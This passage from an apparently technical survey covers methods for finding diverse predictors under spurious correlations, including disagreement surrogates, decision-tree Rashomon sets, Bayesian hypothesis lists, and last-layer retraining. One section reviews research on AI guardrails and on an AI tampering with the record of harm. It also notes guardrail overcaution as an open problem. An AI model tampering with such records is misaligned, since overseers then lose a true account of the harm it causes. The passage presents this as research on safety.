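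The bound can also exceed the number of possible labelings. A class that can label 100 pool inputs in every possible way has a VC dimension of at least 100, which gives a bound of about 10¹⁷⁶. The pool has only about 10³⁰ labelings. By the earlier counting argument, covering all of them to within 10% still takes at least 10¹⁶ heads, which is impractical. The ensemble can be manageable only if developers restrict the rules they take seriously.

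### A cover chosen with unlabelled data

Balcan and Blum (2010), in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, use unlabelled data to impose such a restriction. They add a *compatibility* function, which scores from 0 to 1 how well a rule suits an input. A rule's *incompatibility* is 1 minus its average score, and measuring it requires no labels. For example, developers who expect a gap between classes can score inputs 1 if they are far from a rule's boundary and 0 if they are close to it. For web pages, developers can pair a rule for the words on a page with a rule for the words in links to it, and give the pair a score of 1 whenever both rules give the same label.

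Let t be the incompatibility of the intended rule. The method has four steps:

1. For every labeling of the unlabelled sample that some rule in the class produces, keep the most compatible rule with that labeling.
2. Delete the rules whose incompatibility on the sample exceeds t + ε.
3. Move the most compatible remaining rule into the cover, and delete every rule that disagrees with it on less than 3ε of the sample. Repeat until no rules remain.
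4. Output the rule in the cover that makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled examples.

Step 3 builds a maximal packing, with compatibility deciding the order.

The theorem assumes that the intended rule belongs to the class, that labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, and that the developers know t or a good upper limit on it. Let p be the size of the smallest ε-cover of the rules with incompatibility up to t + 2ε. Let V be the VC dimension of the class or of the set of compatibility functions, whichever is larger. With probability at least 1 − δ, the output has an error of at most 6ε if the numbers of unlabelled and labelled examples are, up to constant factors,

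(V ln(1/ε) + ln(2/δ)) / ε² and ln(p/δ) / ε.

The 6ε is the sum of three terms. The sample is large enough to measure every disagreement to within ε, so two rules that label the sample identically can still differ on up to a fraction ε of all inputs. For the same reason, a disagreement of 3ε on the sample can be up to 4ε on the whole distribution. Choosing from the cover with a limited number of labels adds the last ε.

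The cows and camels example violates the single-distribution assumption because the labelled photographs contain no conflict cases. The theorem still applies if the class includes only predictors that fit the source data and the developers draw both the pool and some later labels from the target distribution.

Compatibility can greatly reduce the number of heads a cover needs. Balcan and Blum give an example with a network of linked items, such as 1,000 photographs in two groups of 500. Every pair within a group is linked, and there are few links between the groups. The intended rule labels one group "cow" and the other "camel", and a rule's incompatibility is the share of links that join photographs with different labels. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the photographs, but four heads form a cover because every rule with low enough incompatibility is close to the intended rule, its reverse,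 "always cow" or "always camel".

The cover also prevents a kind of overfitting. Suppose the developers have 20 labels. A rule that outputs "cow" only for the photographs already labelled "cow" fits every label and separates few linked pairs, but it is wrong on almost half the photographs. It differs from "always camel" on at most 20 photographs, so the cover can represent it by "always camel", which the developers then reject because it contradicts the "cow" labels.

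If the target photographs form four such groups, one for each combination of animal and background, 16 rules give all the photographs within each group the same label. The source data fix the labels of two groups, which leaves four rules, A, B, A-and-B and A-or-B. Compatibility removes the arbitrary labelings within groups but not the mixed heads, A-and-B and A-or-B. With three features and eight groups, 64 rules remain.

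The restriction helps only if the belief behind it is correct. If the data form no groups, every rule may be about equally compatible, and the cover stays large. If the intended rule is less compatible than the developers assumed, step 2 may delete it. Balcan and Blum suggest repeating the procedure with looser limits until some rule fits all the labels, which works as long as the developers can get more labels.

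The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of heads, as in the earlier bound for selecting a head. Step 1 is harder because it requires a list of every labeling the class can produce. For linear classifiers in a few dimensions, this list grows only polynomially with the sample size, so a computer can work through it. For a neural network, developers would have to replace the list with a search.

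### When the search finds nothing

If the search finds a new head, developers can check it by measuring its source error and its disagreement with the other heads on fresh inputs. If it finds none, they have no similar way to tell whether no further predictor exists or training failed to find one. The procedure stops and the ensemble looks complete in both cases.

The search also has to maximize the new head's smallest rate of disagreement with the existing heads, not its average rate. Suppose the ensemble already contains A and B, and the four two-feature inputs are equally common. On each conflict case, a third consistent head must disagree with exactly one of them, so its rates of disagreement with A and B always add up to 50%. The rates are 0% and 50% for a copy of A, and 25% and 25% for A-and-B. Both pairs average 25%, so a search that maximizes the average can't distinguish the copy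 from the new predictor.

Even with a single existing head, a computer can't maximize disagreement directly. The number of disagreements changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow, so researchers minimize a smooth substitute called a *surrogate*. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, ask whether minimizing a surrogate really maximizes disagreement. Their measure for a new predictor f is

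α P(f disagrees with the existing head on a target input) − P(f is wrong on a source input),

where α sets the balance between the two terms. They count D-BAT among the methods that pursue this goal. A surrogate is *Bayes consistent* if bringing it to its minimum always brings the true measure to its maximum, given unlimited data and a learner that can express any function.

Marchant and colleagues prove that two earlier surrogates are not Bayes consistent when there are more than two labels. Suppose α is 1, there are three possible labels, and a certain kind of photograph makes up 4% of the source data and 6% of the target data. The training label and the existing head's label for these photographs are both "cow". Disagreeing on them gains 6 points on the target and loses 4 on the source, so the best new predictor disagrees. But one of the earlier surrogates, by Ginsberg and others, is lowest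 when "cow" gets a probability of 0.4 and the other labels get 0.3 each, so the new predictor still outputs "cow".

The replacement loss on target inputs is

−log(1 − p(y)),

where p(y) is the probability that the new predictor gives to the existing head's label. Marchant and colleagues present a proof that this loss, combined with cross-entropy on the source data, is Bayes consistent for any number of labels.

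Their definitions appear to leave a gap, however. In the example, the new surrogate is also lowest when "cow" gets 0.4, and its value doesn't depend on how the other two labels share the remaining 0.6. If they get 0.5 and 0.1, the predictor disagrees, but if they get 0.3 each, the loss is the same and "cow" is still the most probable label. Developers could close the gap by choosing the most probable other label whenever the existing head's label gets less than one half.

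The new loss makes little difference for the perfectly correlated proxies in the earlier examples. With two labels, it equals both earlier surrogates, and also the D-BAT penalty when the first model is certain of its labels. With more labels, the inconsistency Marchant and colleagues prove concerns inputs that occur in both the source and target data. For conflict cases that never occur in training, no source term pulls the new predictor back towards the existing head's label, so the earlier surrogates favour disagreement there too.

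The new loss did better in experiments with more labels. Marchant and colleagues compared it with one of the earlier surrogates on 130 combinations of model and distribution shift from 11 image benchmarks. The search trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed network. In almost 80% of cases, the new loss found a value at least as high as the earlier surrogate did. The true maximum was intractable to compute, so they could not tell how close either search came to it.

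They used these values to calculate upper limits on a model's error. An incomplete search makes these limits too low, just as it makes the ensemble in the stopping procedure too small. When the limits should have failed only rarely, they failed too often with both surrogates. An incomplete search could explain this, but so could a violation of the limits' other assumptions.

Bayes consistency also assumes a learner that can express any function, whereas the guarantee of a manageable ensemble requires a class with limited flexibility. Marchant and colleagues chose Bayes consistency, the weaker property, because nobody has proved consistency for the restricted classes that deep networks represent. Neither form of consistency would ensure that gradient descent reaches the minimum.

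### Decision trees that a computer can list in full

For some simpler models, a computer can replace the search with a complete list. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, provided the first such list for small decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and gives a label at the end of each path, called a leaf. They score a tree by

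(share of training examples it gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves),

and the Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is within a chosen margin of the best.

Suppose that binary features all match the label in training and that λ = 0.01. A tree that splits only on the animal has two leaves and makes no mistakes, so it scores 0.02, as does a tree that splits only on the background. The mixed head A-and-B needs three leaves and scores 0.03, which is 50% more. The penalty on leaves thus favors pure heads, which disagreement alone did not do. With a margin of 10%, the Rashomon set contains only the pure heads, one for each feature, and coverage is exact if the designers intended any of them. If they intended A-and-B, the margin would have to be at least 50%.

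Real datasets give much larger sets. With only ten binary features and at most four questions on any path, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees, too many to check one by one. TreeFARMS, the algorithm of Xin and colleagues, builds trees piece by piece and calculates the best score each unfinished tree could still reach. If that score is outside the margin, the algorithm discards that tree and every tree that could grow from it. It also saves memory by storing trees with equal scores together.

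On the Monk2 benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ trees within 10% of the best in 46 seconds. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, a margin of 15% and a smaller penalty on leaves gave 10¹² trees, too many to fit in memory.

Xin and colleagues also tried to find the Monk2 set by sampling. One method, which draws trees from a Bayesian posterior distribution, found only 488 distinct trees in the same 46 seconds. Others, such as random forests, found about 20,000, and most of the sampled trees were outside the margin. They note that they could see how little sampling had found only because they had the full list. Developers who stop adding networks because training has produced nothing new don't have such a list.

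With the full list, a computer can run the stopping test exactly, by checking whether any tree disagrees with every current head on more than ε of the pool. The result applies to every tree on the list, but the intended rule is on the list only if it is a tree of the permitted size with a score inside the margin. The ensemble may be far smaller than the list, because many trees can label the pool identically.

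Developers who use TreeFARMS must choose the margin in advance, and if they stop it early, the best trees may be missing. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduced SORTD, an algorithm that lists trees from best to worst. Developers can stop it at any time and know that every omitted tree scores no better than the last one listed. In tests on 30 datasets with sets of up to a million trees, SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and used up to ten times less memory. It can also list regression trees, which predict numbers instead of labels.

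Stopping early, however, can miss the intended rule, which may be far down the list. With ten features and four questions per path, the set may still exceed 10¹² trees. Arslan and colleagues also cite methods for exploring the Rashomon sets of rule sets, risk scores, additive models, random forests and kernel ridge regression, but some of these methods don't list every model.

SORTD accepts only binary features and becomes intractable for deep trees or very large datasets. To apply it to photographs, developers would first have to turn each image into a short set of yes-or-no features. If those features record the grass and the sand but nothing about the animal, no tree SORTD lists can tell a cow from a camel.

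## Keeping every hypothesis with enough posterior weight

A Bayesian learner can rank hypotheses by probability, much as SORTD ranks decision trees by score, and keep every hypothesis above a cutoff. Unlike a cover built by disagreement, this list doesn't depend on how much its members differ.

The *prior* gives every hypothesis a weight before training, and the weights add up to 1. Each hypothesis h also assigns a probability P(D | h) to the data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the weight of the hypothesis after training:

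P(h | D) = P(h) P(D | h) / Σⱼ P(hⱼ) P(D | hⱼ).

Priors usually favour simple hypotheses. One standard choice gives a program of n bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals, and likewise favours theories that fit the data and have short descriptions.

### Labels without noise

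Suppose every hypothesis is a deterministic rule and the training labels contain no mistakes. Once a rule gets a label wrong, its posterior is zero. A rule consistent with every label so far has a posterior equal to its prior divided by the total prior of all consistent rules, so its posterior never falls below its prior.

Because the priors add up to 1, at most 1/w hypotheses can have a prior of w or more. If developers keep every consistent hypothesis with a prior of at least w, they keep the intended one as long as its prior is that high. To include an intended hypothesis with a prior of 2⁻²⁰, they may need to keep up to 1,048,576 hypotheses.

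Coverage is then exact for any target distribution and any mix rate, and developers don't need an unlabelled pool to build the list. The list's length also doesn't depend on how many labelings the class can produce.

### Labels with noise

If some labels are wrong, an unlucky run of labels can lower the true hypothesis's posterior. A large drop is unlikely, which we can show by tracking W = 1/q, where q is the true hypothesis's posterior. Let P\*(z) be the probability that the true hypothesis gives to the next observation z, and let qⱼ and Pⱼ(z) be the same quantities for hypothesis j.

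1. By Bayes' rule, the observation z changes W from 1/q to Σⱼ qⱼ Pⱼ(z) / (q P\*(z)).
2. The average of this new value is its sum over all z, with each term multiplied by P\*(z), because the data come from the true hypothesis. P\*(z) cancels, which leaves Σⱼ qⱼ Σ_z Pⱼ(z) / q.
3. The probabilities Pⱼ(z) add up to 1 for each j, and so do the weights qⱼ. The average is therefore 1/q, the old value of W. (It can be lower if the true hypothesis gives some observations a probability of zero.)

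For example, suppose the true hypothesis and one rival each have a posterior of 0.5. The true hypothesis gives the label "cow" a probability of 0.9, and the rival gives it 0.1. If the label is "cow", the true hypothesis's posterior rises to 0.9 and W falls from 2 to 1.11. If the label is "camel", the true hypothesis's posterior falls to 0.1 and W rises to 10. The average W is 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, the same as before the label was observed.

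A *supermartingale* is a process that never rises on average. If a supermartingale W starts at W₀ and never goes below zero, then by Ville's inequality (1939) the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most W₀/λ. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) describes this as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains it by comparing W to the price of a stock. An investor could buy at W₀ and sell as soon as the price reached λ. If the chance of reaching λ were greater than W₀/λ, this would make money on average, which is impossible if the price never rises on average.

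If the truth has prior w, then W₀ is 1/w, and setting λ to 1/(δw) makes the probability that W ever reaches λ at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's posterior never falls below δw. Because posteriors sum to 1, at most 1/(δw) hypotheses can have a posterior of at least δw at any time. For w = 2⁻²⁰ and δ = 5%, this limit is about 21 million.

Bengio and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved much. Suppose the truth gives the first observation a probability of 5%, a rival gives it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If the truth has a prior of 1%, there is a 5% chance that its posterior drops to 0.0505%, almost exactly 5% of its prior, and stays there.

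Developers could avoid this risk by keeping every hypothesis with a prior of at least w, regardless of the data. That list never exceeds 1/w members and always contains the truth, but it never gets shorter. Developers can use Ville's inequality to determine when they can safely remove hypotheses that noisy data make less likely. Applying both cutoffs keeps the list below 1/w members even with noise.

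### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation relies on three assumptions:

- The truth is in the class and has a prior above zero.
- The data come from the truth, so the noise is of the kind it predicts.
- The learner computes the posterior exactly.

Bengio and colleagues give an example of what happens without the first assumption. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by 1.5. Over many tosses, the odds swing arbitrarily far in both directions, so each hypothesis's posterior repeatedly comes close to 1 and then close to 0. Any list that keeps only hypotheses above a fixed posterior cutoff will therefore keep dropping one and then the other.

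Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent data, the true hypothesis eventually has the highest posterior if all hypotheses predict different data. The animal and background rules don't meet this condition on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, because they predict the same data. The result from Ville's inequality doesn't need the condition and applies to every hypothesis that gives the observed data the same probabilities as the true process. It therefore keeps both rules, each relative to its own prior.

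### An imitator that asks when the list disagrees

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use such a list to imitate a person, the demonstrator, in an environment that never restarts. Each hypothesis is a policy that the demonstrator might be following, and it assigns a probability to every action based on everything that has happened so far.

1. Rank the policies by posterior.
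2. Keep a policy if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all policies ranked above it. This keeps every policy with a posterior of α or more. The policy in place n has at most 1/n of the combined posterior of the top n, so the list has at most 1/α members.
3. For each action, take the lowest probability that any policy on the list gives it. The imitator takes the action with that probability.
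4. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to act, and update the posterior on the answer.

If three listed policies give "cow" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and "camel" the rest, the imitator uses the lowest probability for each label. It answers "cow" with probability 0.3 and "camel" with probability 0.1, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.6. If each policy always gives a single answer, the imitator answers when all the listed policies agree and asks otherwise.

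Keeping every hypothesis with enough posterior weight combines coverage with selection. Suppose the list consists of A, B, A-and-B and A-or-B, the designers intended A, and the demonstrator makes no mistakes. The imitator asks the demonstrator about the first cow on sand, and the answer eliminates B and A-and-B. It also asks about the first camel on grass, and that answer eliminates A-or-B, leaving only A.

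Cohen and colleagues prove that the demonstrator's true policy stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it is there, the imitator's probability for an action can't exceed the demonstrator's, because the minimum includes the true policy. The imitator therefore never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. A further theorem extends this to whole sequences of events, so events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator.

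They also prove that questions become rarer over time. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions.

The bound is extremely loose in practice. In a toy example, a travel agent chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three clients, who quit if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. There are 531,441 possible policies, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator queried the agent about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so she had to make only about 4% of the recommendations herself. The theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length.

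The example satisfies the theorem's main assumption by construction, since the agent's policy is one of the 531,441 policies. Cohen and colleagues name that assumption and the choice of α as the main weaknesses of their results. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w but have no general method for estimating w.

### A guardrail that refuses when one theory predicts harm

Bengio and colleagues use the same kind of list to decide whether an AI system may take an action. Each theory on the list predicts the probability that the action causes harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the highest prediction is above a set threshold. One plausible theory that predicts a high enough probability of harm can therefore block an action, even if all the others predict that it is safe. If α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds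 the highest prediction.

An experiment tested this on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms and 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards. If a reward is too high, the machine explodes and the episode ends. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. Values in between gave results similar to those of a simpler guardrail that averages the theories' predictions.

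The theorem covers only a small part of that range. With a prior of 1/1,024, it gives a 95% guarantee only when α is below about 0.00005, and it gives no guarantee when α is above 0.001. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing harm.

Bengio and colleagues also discuss a proxy that matches the intended feature perfectly. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records harm as having occurred. While the recording works, the two predict the same data, so more data doesn't change the ratio of their posteriors. For small enough α, though, both very probably remain on the list. If the intended theory counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the data no longer come from the intended theory, and its posterior would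 tend to fall.

### Later designs replace the list with an average

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) also assume that the truth has a positive prior, but their agent averages over all hypotheses instead of listing the best ones. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the best value it predicts is −1 or lower. If L is 1,000, a hypothesis with 1% of the posterior that predicts the worst reward from now on lowers the average by about 10, which can trigger the handover. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy never causes an event of a certain simple kind unless a mentor has already caused one.

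*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows why exact inference matters to such designs. In one example, one planner uses the exact posterior and another uses a learned approximation. Both predict a positive value, so neither defers. The exact planner earns a reward of 1 and the learned one earns 0, even as the learned model's training error approaches zero.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training one network to approximate the posterior's predictions. The system withholds an answer if the network predicts that giving it would raise the risk of harm too much. The paper defines safety relative to the posterior, not the truth. If the intended hypothesis has a posterior of 0.1%, its harm estimate gets only 0.1% of the weight in the prediction. If the guardrail instead used the highest harm estimate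 from a list of hypotheses that included the intended one, that hypothesis could block an action by itself.

In control engineering, *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) requires a safety condition to hold for every model in a credible set. The set contains a chosen share of the posterior, such as 95%, so it can omit an intended rule whose posterior probability is 1%. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks for help when a situation is too far from the ones it already knows, without comparing hypotheses. It would ask about an unfamiliar input even if every plausible rule gave the same answer, and it could miss a conflict case that closely resembles a known input.

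### Drawing hypotheses at random

Instead of listing hypotheses, developers could draw them at random from the posterior. Suppose that hypotheses that behave like the intended rule have a combined posterior of p. The chance that n independent draws all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Setting this equal to δ gives

n = ln(1/δ) / p.

If the intended hypothesis has posterior probability p, an ensemble sampled independently from the posterior needs about 3/p draws to include it with 95% confidence. That is about 300 draws if p is 1% and about 3 million if p is one in a million. A list of every hypothesis with a posterior of at least p has at most 1/p members, so sampling requires about three times as many heads as the longest possible list.

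Sampling has an advantage over a list with a cutoff when many hypotheses behave alike. A neural network can represent the same rule with many different settings of its weights. If a million settings share a posterior of 1% equally, each has a posterior of 10⁻⁸, and a list with a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ omits them all. Three hundred random draws from the posterior would include at least one of them with 95% probability. Grouping hypotheses that give the same labels and adding up their posteriors before applying the cutoff avoids the problem.

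Tolerating some error also increases p. With three binary features and equal weight on all 64 consistent predictors, the exact intended rule has a posterior probability of 1/64 and requires about 192 draws. If the developers accept one wrong answer among the six unseen inputs, seven predictors qualify, and 28 draws are enough. But with 100 conflict cases that a learner can label in any way, and equal weight on every labeling, about 10 million draws are still needed even if the developers tolerate errors on 25% of the cases.

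Independently trained networks are at best a rough version of this procedure. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) cites ensembles of such networks among the approximate Bayesian methods for learning a set of plausible models. Each training run draws a predictor at random, but the starting weights and the training algorithm determine the probabilities, which need not match any posterior the developers would choose. For the linear heads discussed earlier, every run approaches the same classifier, so the chance of drawing a pure head is zero even if pure heads have a large posterior weight.

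The formula also shows what developers can infer from a failed search. In the collage experiments, none of 32 ordinarily trained networks learned any tile except the handwritten digit. If each run had a 9% chance of learning another tile, all 32 runs would miss it about 5% of the time. The result is good evidence against a chance much above 9%, but not against a chance of 1%. Heads trained with a diversity loss are not independent draws, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

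### When the proxy is simpler than the intended rule

The main objection to choosing hypotheses by posterior is that proxies are often simpler than the intended hypothesis. Suppose the shortest program for the background rule has 10 bits and the shortest for the animal rule has 20. The background rule then starts with 1,024 times the weight, and no number of images of cows on grass will change that ratio. A learner that uses only the most probable rule, or the weighted average of the two, will classify by background.

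The intended rule can stay on the list even when a simpler proxy outranks it, but the list must then be long. If the cutoff is low enough to keep a 20-bit rule, both rules stay on the list, and their disagreement about the first cow on sand shows that a label is needed. If labels are noise-free, that one label decides between them. If 10% of labels are wrong, each correct label on a conflict case multiplies the animal rule's odds against the background rule by 9, so four correct labels are enough to put the animal rule ahead.

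The list's length can still make the method unusable. Each extra bit in the intended rule doubles the longest possible list, and a 100-bit rule could require 10³⁰ members. The members of a longer list also tend to disagree more. If the list contains all 64 consistent predictors on three binary features, a system that acts only when they are unanimous has to ask about each of the six unseen inputs, so it never generalizes. If the list contains only A, B and C, the system never needs more than two questions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

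Developers must also set the cutoff without knowing the intended rule's prior. If they set it too high, the intended rule may be missing from the start, and they won't be able to detect the mistake from source data that fit the proxy perfectly.

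## Combining heads when no single head is right

The guarantees so far require that one head, or one hypothesis on a list, matches the intended rule. Developers who have some labels from the target distribution can also combine the heads' outputs, and the combination can be exactly right even if every head is often wrong.

### A lookup table for three mixed heads

The three mixed heads from the three-feature example, H₁, H₂ and H₃, have zero diversity loss, but the best of them is wrong on 25% of inputs whichever feature the designers intended. Each of the eight inputs produces a different combination of three outputs, so the combination determines the input and therefore the value of every feature.

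| Outputs of H₁ H₂ H₃ | Input (A B C) | Label if A was intended | Label if B was intended | Label if C was intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 011 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 000 | 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Developers only need a label for each row of the table, not knowledge of how the heads mix the features. The finished table reproduces any rule on the three bits, including mixed rules such as A-and-B. The same argument works for K balanced, mutually independent heads, provided all 2^K inputs are equally common.

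Combining heads can take many labels, because training supplies only the top and bottom rows. That leaves up to six entries to label for three features and up to 2^K − 2 for K features. Choosing among K pure heads takes far fewer. If the labels contain no mistakes, developers can label an input on which half the remaining heads output 1, discard the heads that were wrong, and repeat.

| Features (K) | Labels to fill the table | Labels to choose among K pure heads |
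|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 4 |

These figures apply when developers choose which inputs to label. If they label random inputs instead, they need about 20 labels on average to fill the table for three features, and about 7,700 for ten.

With three-bit inputs, the heads don't reduce the number of labels needed, because labelling six rows is the same as labelling the six unseen inputs. They help when many inputs share a row. A pool of 10,000 photographs falls into eight groups, and one label covers every photograph of a cow on sand under a clear sky, as long as each head gives the same output for all of them.

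Developers can also use fewer labels by considering only majority votes of the three heads, in which they may invert some heads. A is the majority vote of the heads as they are, B inverts H₃, and C inverts H₂. The training data leave four such votes as candidates, and labels for the inputs 110 and 101 decide between them. This shortcut can fail, because a weighted vote of the heads reproduces A in only 42 of the 120 ensembles with zero loss, including the 18 that contain A. The full table works for all 120.

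### Weighted sums of linear heads

Suppose d linear heads use d features, and their weight vectors w₁ to w_d have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Any intended direction g is then a weighted sum of them:

g = (g·w₁) w₁ + (g·w₂) w₂ + … + (g·w_d) w_d.

In the earlier example, where each feature was always between 1 and 2 in absolute value, the worst pair of independent heads had the scores (weighted totals) 2A − B and A + 2B. Each head had an error of 14.8% against the feature it came closest to. But the pair determines both features exactly, because twice the first score plus the second is 5A, and twice the second minus the first is 5B. The combination must use the scores because the heads' final outputs of 0 or 1 discard too much information.

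A weighted sum also works for the doctor who weighs ten symptoms equally. The best of the ten pure heads had a 40% error against that rule, but adding all ten scores reproduces it exactly.

In their paper on ACE, Daniels and colleagues define the goal as one head per concept, but they allow that the intended classifier may be a more complicated function of the learned heads. They expect, but do not show, that a "basis" of distinct concepts would still help. The examples above support this expectation and also show that the members of a basis need not be pure.

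### When the heads lack the necessary information

A combination can succeed only if inputs that need different labels also produce different head outputs. This fails if there are too few heads. With only H₁ and H₂, the eight inputs share four rows of the table. If the designers intended A, the inputs 101 and 011 need different labels but produce the same outputs, and so do 100 and 010. The best possible table is wrong on 25% of inputs, which is no better than H₁ alone. The result is the same for B and C.

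An ensemble can also have enough heads and still omit the intended feature. One of the four-feature ensembles with zero DivDis loss consisted of A, B, C and a head that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If the designers intended D, every row contains one input with D = 0 and one with D = 1, so any table is wrong half the time, however many labels the developers collect. The recoding argument does not apply here because it requires mutually independent heads, and these four are independent only in pairs.

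Labels may also be hard to obtain because conflict cases are rare. Suppose they make up 1% of target inputs, spread evenly over the six unseen combinations of three features. Developers who label at random need about 1,470 labels on average to see all six. They can instead search the pool for conflict cases by finding photographs on which H₁, H₂ and H₃ disagree, since these heads agree only on 111 and 000. But a pool of 500 photographs contains only about five conflict cases, so at least one combination would almost certainly be missing. Choosing among pure heads requires only one or two conflict cases for three features.

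### Retraining the last layer

The final layer of a neural network already computes a weighted sum of internal features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes keeping those features and learning only new weights. Its method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), trains a network normally, then refits the last layer on a small dataset in which every combination of label and proxy is equally common.

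The method relies on the network having learned the intended feature even though its predictions mostly follow the proxy. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different degrees of correlation, then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey.

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, normal test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
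|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any conflict cases could recognize the birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. But all these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have given them much of their ability to recognize birds.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images that join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture that is harder to classify. When the digit perfectly predicted the picture's class in training, the networks used only the digit and scored 0% in the worst group. Blanking out the digit is an unreliable way to test what the networks learned about the picture, because a blank half looks more like a 1 than a 0, so the researchers fitted a linear classifier to the networks' internal features, using balanced data. The classifier identified the picture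 with high accuracy when it showed a 7 or 9, or a coat or dress, but not when it showed a car or truck. When the correlation was 99% instead of perfect, the networks learned cars and trucks well. New weights can't recover a feature that the network has barely learned, so perfect correlation with a much simpler proxy is the hardest case for this method.

Some later work tries to reduce the annotation that retraining requires. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar studied last-layer retraining with fewer annotations in 2023, and *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) aims to avoid group annotations (labels for the proxy) altogether. Some methods look for conflict cases among the training examples that a first network gets wrong, but when the correlation is perfect, the training set contains no conflict cases. One of these methods, JTT (Just Train Twice), reached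 only 26.5% worst-group accuracy when Lee and colleagues ran it on the perfectly correlated version of Waterbirds.

### Four labels against 128

Lee and colleagues compared the number of labels needed to select a head with the number needed to learn new weights. They used perfectly correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA and gave each method between 4 and 128 labelled target examples. DivDis used its labels only to choose between two heads. A second method added the labelled examples, all conflict cases, to the training set of an ordinary network. A third, DFR, refitted the last layer on a balanced set of the same size.

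DivDis with 4 labels did better than either DFR or ordinary training with 128. DFR needed fewer labels than ordinary training to reach a given accuracy, and DivDis remained well ahead of both when it chose its labels at random.

The methods compared differ in their training data as well as in whether they select or combine. Before receiving any labels, DivDis trained on unlabelled target photographs, which included birds on the "wrong" backgrounds. The alternatives had no such photographs, although their labelled examples were better chosen than a random sample. The result also depends on one of the two heads being nearly right, in which case selecting it takes few labels. If both heads were mixed, 4 labels would only identify the better one, which would still be bad.

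### Orthogonal directions and a small probe

As a compromise between selecting one head and refitting a whole layer, developers can learn a few directions from the source data and use target labels only to weight them. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does this with features from a pretrained network.

1. Convert every image into a list of numbers with the pretrained network, for example 1,024 of them.
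2. Find the direction in this space that best predicts the source labels.
3. Find the next best direction at right angles to all earlier ones, and repeat until there are d directions.
4. Fit a linear classifier, called a probe, to the d resulting scores with a small set of target labels.

A probe can combine directions that are not good heads on their own. Suppose two interchangeable features, A and B, are perfectly correlated in training. The first direction is then the equal mix A + B, as in ordinary training. The second must be orthogonal to the first, which leaves only A − B, and this direction barely predicts the source labels. Neither direction isolates A or B, but their sum is 2A and their difference is 2B, so the probe can learn either feature.

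Chen and colleagues prove that the probe's excess error, compared with the best linear classifier on all the features, is at most about

‖g − g_d‖ + (√d + B√log(1/δ)) / √M.

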